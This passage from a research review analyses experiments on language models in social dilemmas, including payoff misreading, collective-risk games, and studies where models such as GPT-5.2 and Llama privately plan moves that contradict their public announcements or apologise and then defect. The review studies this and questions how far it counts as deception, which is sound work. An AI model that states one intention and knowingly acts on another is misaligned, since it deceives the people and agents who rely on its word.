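| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues say their data don't show why, but the models may have misread the payoffs.

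The payoffs in this game were penalties, which players were supposed to keep low. If both chose option A, each got 6, and if both chose option B, each got 2. If they chose differently, the one who chose A got 0 and the one who chose B got 10. Option B was therefore the cooperative move. But if a model mistakenly treated the penalties as rewards, B would be the selfish move, because it gives 10 instead of 6 against A and 2 instead of 0 against B, and mutual A would be the best outcome for the pair. Such a model would choose B when told to be selfish and A when told to be cooperative, which is the pattern in the table.

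Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising penalties instead of minimising them when it played in Vietnamese at a small payoff scale. The Arabic and Chinese prompts could cause the same mistake, because they list penalties but include an instruction to maximise a reward. This also makes language effects difficult to interpret, as Han and colleagues recognise. Four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff scale in English, but the prompts differed in more than language.

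If misreading explains the reversal, some of the measured cooperation comes from players who meant to play selfishly but misread the payoffs. A cooperation rate is hard to interpret without checking that the player understands the payoffs, as with the people who contributed when playing with computers.

### Does a model play the strategy it writes?

Comparing written strategies with turn-by-turn play requires the same model to write a strategy for a game and then play that game live. A search limited to one query of a preprint archive found no such study of a social dilemma, though one may well exist. The closest match was *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), which used rock-paper-scissors. In that game, the best strategy against a clever opponent is to choose at random. The model couldn't do this when it chose its moves directly, but when the prompt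 told it to choose in code, it wrote a program that picked at random.

This gap between writing and playing reflects the model's limited ability to produce random choices, not a conflict between cooperation and self-interest. The program also asked the user to type in a move and announced the winner, as in a typical beginner's programming exercise, so the model may have reproduced familiar code without working out a strategy.

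Anwar and Georgalos's experiment comes closer in one respect, because GPT-5.2 announced rules in chat before it played. However, few rounds tested those rules.

In separate studies, GPT-4o's neutral programs cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds, and Huynh and colleagues classified 10.2% of the same model's live games as always-defect. These results don't establish whether GPT-4o cooperates less in live play than in the programs it writes, or whether the two differ at all, because the studies used different setups. The programs played 1,000 rounds for points, while the live games had ten rounds and used penalties. The live players also had cooperative or selfish personalities and faced different opponents. Any of these differences could account for the results.

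A better test would use the same instructions for writing a strategy and for playing turn by turn, and the model would play its live games against fixed programs, as in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The experimenter could then feed the history of each live game into the program the model wrote and compare the program's moves with the model's, especially after defections.

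The experimenter would also need several written strategies from each model. Suppose a model chooses afresh each time it writes a strategy or plays, picking tit-for-tat 60% of the time and grim trigger 40% of the time. The strategy it plays would then differ from the one it wrote in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though it chooses the same way in both settings. Playing live would be shown to make a difference only if played strategies differed from written ones more often than written ones differed from each other.

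### Strategies the other player can read

In all these studies, the other player cannot see the strategy. If opponents can read it before deciding, it also becomes a signal, and a selfish player may have good reason to write a cooperative strategy.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and can inspect the opponent's current code during the game. The models also see their opponent's code from the previous round of submissions, so they can revise their own in response. A cooperative program here might reflect a willingness to cooperate or an attempt to get the opponent's program to cooperate.

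*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses no code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes everything. Each player's strategy is a short text, and a language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Unlike in an ordinary dictator game, a player who is the dictator in one round is the recipient in another, and other dictators can refuse to share with anyone whose text says "always take".

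Glass had nine strategies play every other strategy and themselves in both roles. The scores assume that extra money matters less the more a player has, so that v units are worth ln(1 + v). Taking is then worth 4.11 to the dictator and sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. The last column below adds up the plain amounts of money instead, using Glass's record of who shared with whom:

| Strategy | Shares given | Shares received | Score | Money |
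|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share with those who would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 | 540 |
| Cooperation coalition: share with cooperators unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 | 660 |
| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 | 600 |
| Generous: always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 | 420 |
| Selfish: always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 | 570 |

Selfish came last of the nine because only Generous shared with it. Glass concludes that readable strategies favour conditional cooperation, but that conclusion depends on the scoring. If the scores were simply money, Selfish would come third, ahead of Mirror, because splitting 60 units creates no new money. Glass's sensitivity analysis shows that cooperation wins only if a player values half the endowment more than half as much as all of it. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies took part.

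Players can't write one strategy and secretly follow another, because the model carries out the text they submit. A player who wants to take where Mirror would share has to submit a different text, which the others can read. The remaining gap between stated policies and observed play comes from how the model interprets the text. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and when Glass had two other models judge the same 81 pairs, one agreed with it on 79 and the other on 78.

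Some texts also leave the decision open. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each will share if the other would, so sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. The model chose to share, and that cooperation came from its interpretation of the strategy.

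## What language models say pays and what they contribute

An experimenter can ask a model for less than a complete strategy, such as which of two strategies would earn it more, and then watch what it does. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this with five models during a game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, so the answers and the contributions come from the same player. Many of these researchers had also worked on the ten-round games with penalties.

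### A shared pool with a target

Their game is a collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all six contributions. Players never get their contributions back. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, they keep whatever they haven't contributed. If it falls short, a single random draw decides the outcome for the whole group, and with probability p they all lose their remaining units.

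If the players split the target equally, each gives 20 units and finishes with the other 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40 × (1 − p) on average. The group can't do better than one of these two outcomes, because any units beyond 120 are wasted, and so are all the units in a pool that falls short. The two are equally good when

40 × (1 − p) = 20,

so the switch comes at p = 1/2. At a risk of 0.1, giving nothing is worth 36 units and reaching the target is worth 20. At 0.9, giving nothing is worth only 4.

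When the risk is below one half, the game isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, because everyone earns more on average if nobody contributes. At zero risk, a contribution costs the giver money and helps no one.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20, the last two in versions without extended reasoning. They played 3,950 games:

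| Design | Games |
|---|---|
| Six copies of one model, at 11 risk levels from 0 to 1 | 550 |
| The same prompt again, with questions during the game | 150 |
| Changed prompts or sampling settings | 750 |
| One model with five partners who follow a fixed rule | 1,000 |
| Two different models in one group | 1,500 |

In the first design, four of the five models gave about the same amount at every risk level above zero. These are the average totals per player, out of 40:

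| Model | Risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.9 | Games reaching the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |

GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to give nothing when there was no risk. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups typically had 108 units before the last round and finished with the same total. All of these groups would have reached the target if each player had repeated its previous move. Human groups in the 2008 experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

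### Which strategy pays more

Huynh and colleagues questioned the models in 150 of their games, in which the risk was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In rounds 1, 5 and 10, after the model in seat 1 had moved, they asked it ten questions about the game, each in a separate call. They kept the answers out of the game and the model's later prompts. Eight of the questions were about facts stated in the rules, and the models answered them correctly all 3,600 times.

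The researchers call the other two "value questions". The more useful one described two strategies for the whole game. Under strategy A, the player gives 2 in every round, the group reaches the target, and the player finishes with 20 for certain. Under strategy B, the player gives nothing, the group misses the target, and the player keeps 40 unless disaster strikes. The model had to pick the strategy that leaves the player with more cash on average, or answer that they are equal. The right answer is B when the disaster risk is 0.1, "equal" when it is 0.5, and A when it is 0.9.

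| Model | Correct at 0.1 | Correct at 0.5 | Correct at 0.9 | Seat 1 gives at 0.1 | Seat 1 gives at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 97% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 80% | 80% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 40% | 20% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

The first three models changed their answers about what pays more as the risk changed, as they should, but hardly changed their contributions. At a risk of 0.1, they almost always answered that giving nothing pays more, but they still gave about 20 units.

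Qwen3-235B answered at every risk level that giving nothing pays more, but the player asked these questions always gave about 18 units. Its answers also contradict each other. The second value question asked how much a player who gives nothing would end up with on average if the group missed the target. At a risk of 0.9, Qwen3-235B correctly answered 4 in 97% of cases, yet in the comparison it always ranked giving nothing above a guaranteed 20. Huynh and colleagues leave the second question out of their main analysis because it can be read in two ways, but here the model evidently read it as intended. A model that calculates a value correctly in one answer may therefore not use it in the next, let alone when it decides how much to give.

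None of these questions was about what the model would do, what it ought to do or what it expected from the others. A model that answers "B" has ranked two outcomes by average cash, so it doesn't break a promise if it then gives 20 units. The prompt for the game didn't give average cash as the goal.

The question also ties the player's own choice to the group's result. It leaves out the cases where a player gives nothing and the others still reach the target, or where a player gives 20 units and the group still fails. This hardly matters for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because its five copies almost always gave 100 units in total. The sixth player's 20 units therefore decided the result, and strategies A and B were close to the real alternatives.

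At a risk of 0.1, a player who valued everyone's money equally would keep all 40 units if the five partners gave 20 each. By giving nothing instead of 20, that player gains 16 units on average (36 instead of 20). The five partners lose 10 between them on average, because each now has a 10% chance of losing the remaining 20 units. A player might still have other reasons to give 20.

Risk aversion is a better reason. Economists often measure it on a scale where 0 means caring only about the average payoff and 1 means valuing every doubling of one's money equally. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player at 0.85 or above would prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. A player at 1 or above would accept no chance of ending with nothing, and so would give the fair share at every positive risk and nothing at zero risk, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. But risk aversion can't explain why the other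 four models gave at zero risk. The value questions didn't cover zero risk, where a mismatch between what the models said paid and what they contributed would have been hardest to justify.

The difference could also come from how much reasoning each prompt let the model write before answering. The request for a move told the model to output only its decision, while the question ruled out only text after the answer. Huynh and colleagues suggest that questions may prompt calculation while requests to act bring out a default response, but they didn't test this.

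### Neutral wording and a stated goal

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", told players that the group must reach its target and described the loss as a disaster. In one version, Huynh and colleagues replaced these phrases with plain ones. In another, they kept the plain wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Model | Original, risk 0 | Neutral, risk 0 | Goal stated, risk 0 | Goal stated, risk 0.1 | Goal stated, risk 0.9 |
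|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk, so the moral language wasn't what kept the models giving. Stating the goal nearly stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from giving at zero risk, but at a risk of 0.1 they again gave about 20 units. Nobody checked whether they would answer the value question the same way under this prompt. If they would, the gap between their answers and their contributions would remain even when the goal was stated clearly.

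GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to give little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Its drop to 7.7 units at low risk is also evidence that a fixed, strong dislike of risk doesn't explain its earlier play. But 53 of its 60 players at a risk of 0.1 still gave something, and all of it was wasted because none of their groups reached the target. Qwen3-235B cut its contributions at both low and high risk, and the cut at high risk hurt it. There, its players gave 10.1 units on average and no group reached the target, so each player could expect to end up with only about 3 units.

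The goal had only one wording, and the models were never told to care about the group's earnings. Some of the change might therefore come from having any goal at all.

Smaller edits had larger effects on some models. The original prompt mentions the equal split twice, once as an average of 2 per player per round and once in an example. When Huynh and colleagues deleted both mentions, Qwen3-235B's average contribution at risks of 0.1 and 0.9 rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and Grok 4.20's rose from 35.1 to 40.0, its full endowment. The equal split had apparently served as a reference point for these models, much as the numbers already in a contribution table influenced people. One rewording that kept every rule and both mentions lowered Grok 4.20's average to 20.6, so its high contributions were largely a response to phrasing. The other three models stayed within a unit of their original averages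 in both cases.

### Partners who give 0, 2 or 4

Huynh and colleagues also measured what a contribution table would show without asking for one, by seating one model with five partners who always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4. The model saw its partners' moves in the history but didn't know that they followed a script. Here are its average totals over five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
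|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |
| *Earns the most* | 0 | 0 below p = 1/2, 20 above | 0 |

The first three rows resemble the hump-shaped tables that a few of the Zurich students filled in, but here the 120 threshold explains the shape. The pool can't reach 120 when the partners give nothing, and it reaches 120 without the model's help when they give 4 each, so a contribution is useful only in the middle column. A player who matched its partners everywhere, as a conditional cooperator does in a public goods game, would waste money when they gave 4 each.

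Qwen3-235B gave the most to partners who gave nothing, as if trying to make up a shortfall of at least 80 units by itself. Grok 4.20's totals depended mainly on its first move, which it then mostly repeated. It opened with 4 in about half of its games.

For the other four models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and the risk of a disaster explained almost none, even in combination with the type of partner. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always chose the most profitable response. So these models respond to what other players do, but hardly take the odds of a disaster into account.

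Some of the giving was reasonable exploration, since nothing in round 1 shows that a model's partners will never contribute. But by round 6 or 7, the contributions so far had determined whether the pool would reach the target. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 1 unit or less after that point. Qwen3-235B gave another 12.1 units with partners who gave nothing and 8.1 with partners who gave 4, while Grok 4.20 gave another 11.1 and 16.2, respectively. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may be partly responsible, although the other three models could evidently calculate it.

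The mixed groups showed similar responses between real models. With five Grok 4.20 players in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 14.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 16.1, all below their usual 20. Small habits could also determine whether a group reached the target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it when playing with copies of itself, but in only 11 of 30 games when the group included one Qwen3-235B player.

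In a simulation where agents copied higher earners, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in a population of six, because whoever gives least in a group earns most. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 0.5 and 0.9, where groups that reach the target do well.

### The decline that most models miss

Contributions in human public goods games usually fall over the rounds, and conditional cooperation is one explanation. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested whether language models show the same decline in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In each game, four copies of a model played ten rounds with the payoffs of the 2001 experiment. Eleven models played enough games to be included in the results, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

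Eight of the models began close to the human average of about half the endowment. People give about 15% by round 10, and none of the models was close to that. Seven gave more than at the start and three gave exactly the same amount. Only Qwen3-32B gave less, and it had started at 15%. In the same environment, a simple program based on the 2001 conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7%, much as people do.

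The other ten models may still be conditional cooperators. If four copies all match the previous average exactly, their contributions stay at the starting level, because contributions fall only if somebody gives less than the others. The three models with flat contributions could be matching exactly or ignoring the others completely. The seven whose contributions rose are harder to reconcile with matching, because at least one copy in each group must have kept giving more than the average, whereas most of the Zurich students gave less. Adding partners who give nothing, as in the collective-risk study, would separate these possibilities.

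Bin Tareaf also varied how the prompts presented the games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, with the wording and payoffs unchanged. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation from 100% to about 1%. Only 8 of 71 comparisons of layout changes showed a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as a selfish persona. The effect of step-by-step reasoning makes it more plausible that a model would respond differently to a question about payoffs than to a request for a move. These were small open models and a single researcher did the work, so the figures may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

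### Twenty-five models in one game

Larger models also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while their scores in games of pure coordination varied much less.

Cooperation rates often vary widely among models from the same developer, although the paper calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. Four of Anthropic's larger models were within 2.5 points of each other, at 69% to 71.5%, but its two smaller Haiku models were at about 40%.

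Cooperation also changed between generations, rising in Google's models and falling in OpenAI's small ones. The paper reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, so defection rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. It mistakenly warns that someone who replaced the first model with the second would get one that defects 33 times as often. The 33 seems to be the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

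A model's average cooperation rate can obscure changes between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Because models differ this much, an experimenter can't compare one model's statements with another model's moves, or even substitute an older version of the same model.

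### Tables and norm ratings from models

No published study seems to compare a language model's contribution table with its single contributions in a social dilemma, or to collect norm ratings from models under both methods. The value questions come closest in one respect, because models answer them about the same game they play, but they ask for a ranking by average cash, not for the moves that a contribution table would record.

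Bin Tareaf had models respond to nine fixed offers in the ultimatum game, between 10 and 50 points out of 100, first under the usual rules and then in a version where refusing earns the responder 40 points. In the second version, a responder trying to earn the most should refuse every offer below 40. Only one of 12 models, a small one trained to reason, did so reliably. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it had learned which offers people typically refuse and didn't adjust to the new payoffs.

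The models answered actual offers one at a time, which is the direct-response method. The usual practical reason for using the strategy method hardly applies to them, because an experimenter can put each offer to a fresh copy of a model, whereas a person would remember earlier offers. Asking another copy for its responses to every possible offer at once would then give a clean test of whether the two methods agree. To test the equivalence claim, the experimenter would also need the model's belief about what the others will contribute and a single contribution made without knowing theirs.

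Norm ratings would need more adaptation. Krupka and Weber's bonus for matching the most common rating works because the raters are different people who must find a shared standard. Copies of one model may agree just because they are copies, and with a mix of models, the most common rating would depend on the mix. *NormCoRe*, a study of norms among AI agents, found that their judgments varied with the model and the language. A difference in ratings between the two elicitation methods would therefore be hard to attribute to the methods unless both were tested with the same model and language.

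## Language models' plans and announcements compared with their moves

The value questions were about payoffs, not about what the models planned to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models twice in every round what they would do, once in private and once in front of the other players.

### A plan, an announcement and a move

Five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. At the start of each round, each agent privately writes down what move it intends to make, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements. The agents then announce their moves one after another, so later speakers have read the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent chooses its actual move in private, with everyone's announcements and its own plan in the prompt. Agents don't have to make the moves they announced. After each round, they see all the moves and payoffs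 and rate how much they trust each other, and the next planning prompt includes these ratings.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Shi and colleagues had five copies of each model play each game 20 times, with ten rounds each time, which makes 1,000 moves per model in each game. In the rules, they told every copy to maximise its own payout.

Only two of the six games are social dilemmas in the strict sense. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and adds $1.20 to everyone's share of the bill, so switching always leaves that diner better off. But each diner earns $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The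 other is a public goods game in which players hold 5 tokens each, and every token contributed pays 0.3 to each player.

In the other four games, the best move depends on what the others do. Going to the El Farol bar is the better choice only if fewer than half of the players go. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers, and otherwise those who didn't volunteer earn $1 more than those who did. In the tragedy of the commons, players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch too much in total. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes.

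### How often the models departed from their announcements

This table shows how often a model's move differed from its announcement. The figure in brackets, calculated from the paper's breakdown, is the share of those cases in which the model's private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
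| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the weakest-link game but broke most of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Across all 18 combinations, the agents departed from their announcements in 49% of moves, and in 79% of those cases the plan had already named a different move from the one announced. That share is above 90% in the conditions with the most departures, which Shi and colleagues emphasise, but far lower for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol and volunteer games.

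A model can break its announcement by acting less selfishly than it said it would. In the diner's dilemma, Llama announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and its groups earned almost $3 each. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, and its groups earned $2 each. A rate of "lying" that only counts broken announcements treats the two models as alike, although it is hard to see what an agent gains by pretending to be selfish.

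The same model, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, where it kept nearly all of its chat promises to human partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The partners, game and prompts all differed, so it's unclear which of them explains the contrast.

### What the private plan predicts

Three of the games have only two possible moves, which makes it easy to work out how often each kind of statement matched the move:

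| Game and model | Plan matches move | Announcement matches move |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| Diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| El Farol bar, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| El Farol bar, Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| El Farol bar, Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
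| Volunteer's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

Plans predicted moves better than announcements did in eight of the nine rows. However, the plans were most accurate where the moves were easiest to predict. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every time, so anyone who had watched a few rounds could have predicted its moves without reading a plan. In the El Farol and volunteer games, where the moves of GPT-5.2 and Claude varied, their plans matched their moves only 54% to 68% of the time.

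The exception, GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, probably comes from the order of events. An agent might plan to volunteer, read that someone else has already offered, announce that it won't volunteer, and then not volunteer, so that its move matches its announcement but not its plan. The paper labels this pattern as planning to lie but then following the announcement, though the agent may simply have changed its mind. Changing plans this way makes sense when the best move depends on what the others do, whereas in the diner's dilemma nothing the others announce can make the cheap dish more profitable than the expensive one.

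Some apparent changes of mind may have been part of the plan. In the planning prompt, agents were asked how they would react to the announcements, but their plans were classified only by the single move they named. If an agent wrote "I'll volunteer unless someone else does" and then stayed out because another agent had announced it would volunteer, it followed its plan but was counted as departing from it.

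The prompt may also partly explain the plan's accuracy. The agent could see its own plan when it chose its move, so a match partly shows that the model follows the text it has just been given. Hiding the plan at that stage would be a harder test. Asking separately for the intended move and the public statement may also have suggested to the agents that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues treat the plans as self-reports that may not reflect how the model reached its move.

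### Honest announcements with and without cooperation

Some models' announcements became more reliable over the ten rounds, though this didn't always mean more cooperation. In the public goods game, the average payoff is 5 plus half of the average contribution, so the reported payoffs reveal how much the agents gave:

| Model | Broken announcements, first and last round | Average tokens given, first and last round |
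|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, 5% | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, 8% | 0.0, 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89%, 90% | 2.0, 0.4 |

GPT-5.2's announcements came to match its contributions mostly because it announced that it would give nothing. Claude's contributions rose as its announcements came to match them. Llama's contributions fell much as they do in human groups, while its announcements stayed as unreliable as before. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, but it kept ordering the expensive dish.

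Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned $0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 and they earned $2.37. The researchers propose that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as cheap talk (costless, non-binding statements).

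The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half of the rounds with Claude and a third of those with GPT-5.2, while the others almost always ordered the expensive one. That is enough to explain the losses, however Llama interpreted the announcements. In its own groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though its partners were announcing expensive ones, which an agent that trusts announcements would not do.

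### Announcements the model didn't write

In a companion experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote the announcements themselves. They told the model that it had publicly announced a certain move and how many other players had announced each move, then asked for its actual move. They tested nine models on every combination of announcements in the same six games, played once in groups of three to five, and took the most common of five answers. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%. The other seven were between 54% and 67%.

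These rates look less alarming when compared with those of a model that ignores the announcement. If each possible move is assigned equally often, such a model departs from the announcement half of the time in the three games with two moves and five times out of six in the three games with six moves, which averages 67% over the games. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size, as if the announcement had no effect on its moves. Most of the other models had lower rates, so they seem to have kept to the assigned announcement somewhat more often than a model that ignored it would.

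Assigning the announcements put every model in the same situations, which makes the models easier to compare. But none of them had stated a policy of its own, so the experiment can't show whether models follow the policies they state. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* argues that models willing to break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow, because a model that always orders the expensive dish will break an assigned promise to order the cheap one, but if it chose its own announcement, it might announce the expensive dish and then order it. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did this after the first round.

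The breakdown by consequences is more informative about social dilemmas. The models departed in 72.9% of cases where doing so could benefit the agent without harming the group, and in 38.4% of cases where it could benefit the agent only at the group's expense.

GPT-5.1 also rated the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 departures. For most models, most of these texts showed little sign that the model recognised it was breaking a promise, and the researchers conclude that the models pursue payoffs without reflection more than they set out to deceive. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may have had little reason to mention a promise it never made. The plans in *When Agents Lie* often described the coming deviation openly, but that study's prompt asked for both the intended move and the announcement.

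### Apologies followed by defection

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) assigned an outcome to the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma, told two copies of a model about it, and let each copy decide whether to apologise. Each could write up to 30 words and pick a reason, such as remorse or repairing trust. The copies then read each other's apologies and chose their next moves. The experiment produced 8,640 records from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

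Claude apologised even after both players cooperated. Mistral apologised after its partner exploited it, then kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. In one version, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty. After only one player had defected, apologies with this compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Mistral.

An agent that apologises and then defects hasn't necessarily broken a promise, because an apology doesn't specify a move. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore call this pattern a mismatch between language and behaviour, and don't treat it as evidence of deception.

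The agent may also have confused the two moves. One version of the game used the same penalties as the ten-round games by Han and colleagues, whose models may have read the penalties as rewards. A model that misread them this way after its partner had exploited it would mistake its own penalty of 10 for a win, and might well apologise. It would then choose the defecting option when it tried to cooperate.

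That is a guess about Mistral, and the pattern alone can't confirm it. An agent that writes "I will cooperate" and then defects may have mislabelled the moves, or it may have knowingly broken its word. Asking each model which option is the cooperative one and which outcome it would prefer would distinguish these cases.

### Choosing a policy and carrying it out

An agent may also choose a policy that its own reasoning doesn't support, or fail to carry out the policy it has chosen, without misleading anyone or mislabelling anything. Two experiments outside social dilemmas test the choice of policy and its execution separately.

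In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) used matching pennies, a game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two options. Row earns more if the choices match, and Column earns more if they differ. A predictable player loses, so the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

To avoid being exploited, Row has to choose Top with a probability p that gives Column the same expected prize from Left and Right. In units of the basic prize, Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, and these are equal at p = 1/2. Row's own prize for matching on Top doesn't appear in the calculation, so Row should still choose Top half of the time if that prize rises.

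Foster raised it to eight times the basic prize. Six models that reasoned before answering then chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 96% of people in an earlier experiment. In many of the replies Foster read, the models worked out the correct probabilities but then argued for one option anyway.

The second task had no opponent or prizes. Foster told the models to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 1/3, and another letter otherwise. Each decision took place in a fresh conversation. When the probabilities were unequal, four of the six models always chose the likelier letter if they reasoned first, and the other two almost always did. Showing the models their previous choices made them alternate between the letters or choose each one a set number of times. With equal probabilities, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas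 a fair coin would do that in about 12 of the 48.

A random number generator largely solved this problem. The average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about as close as chance allows. But the generator didn't make models choose a mix. In matching pennies, Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize was higher than the lowest level, and kept choosing Top.

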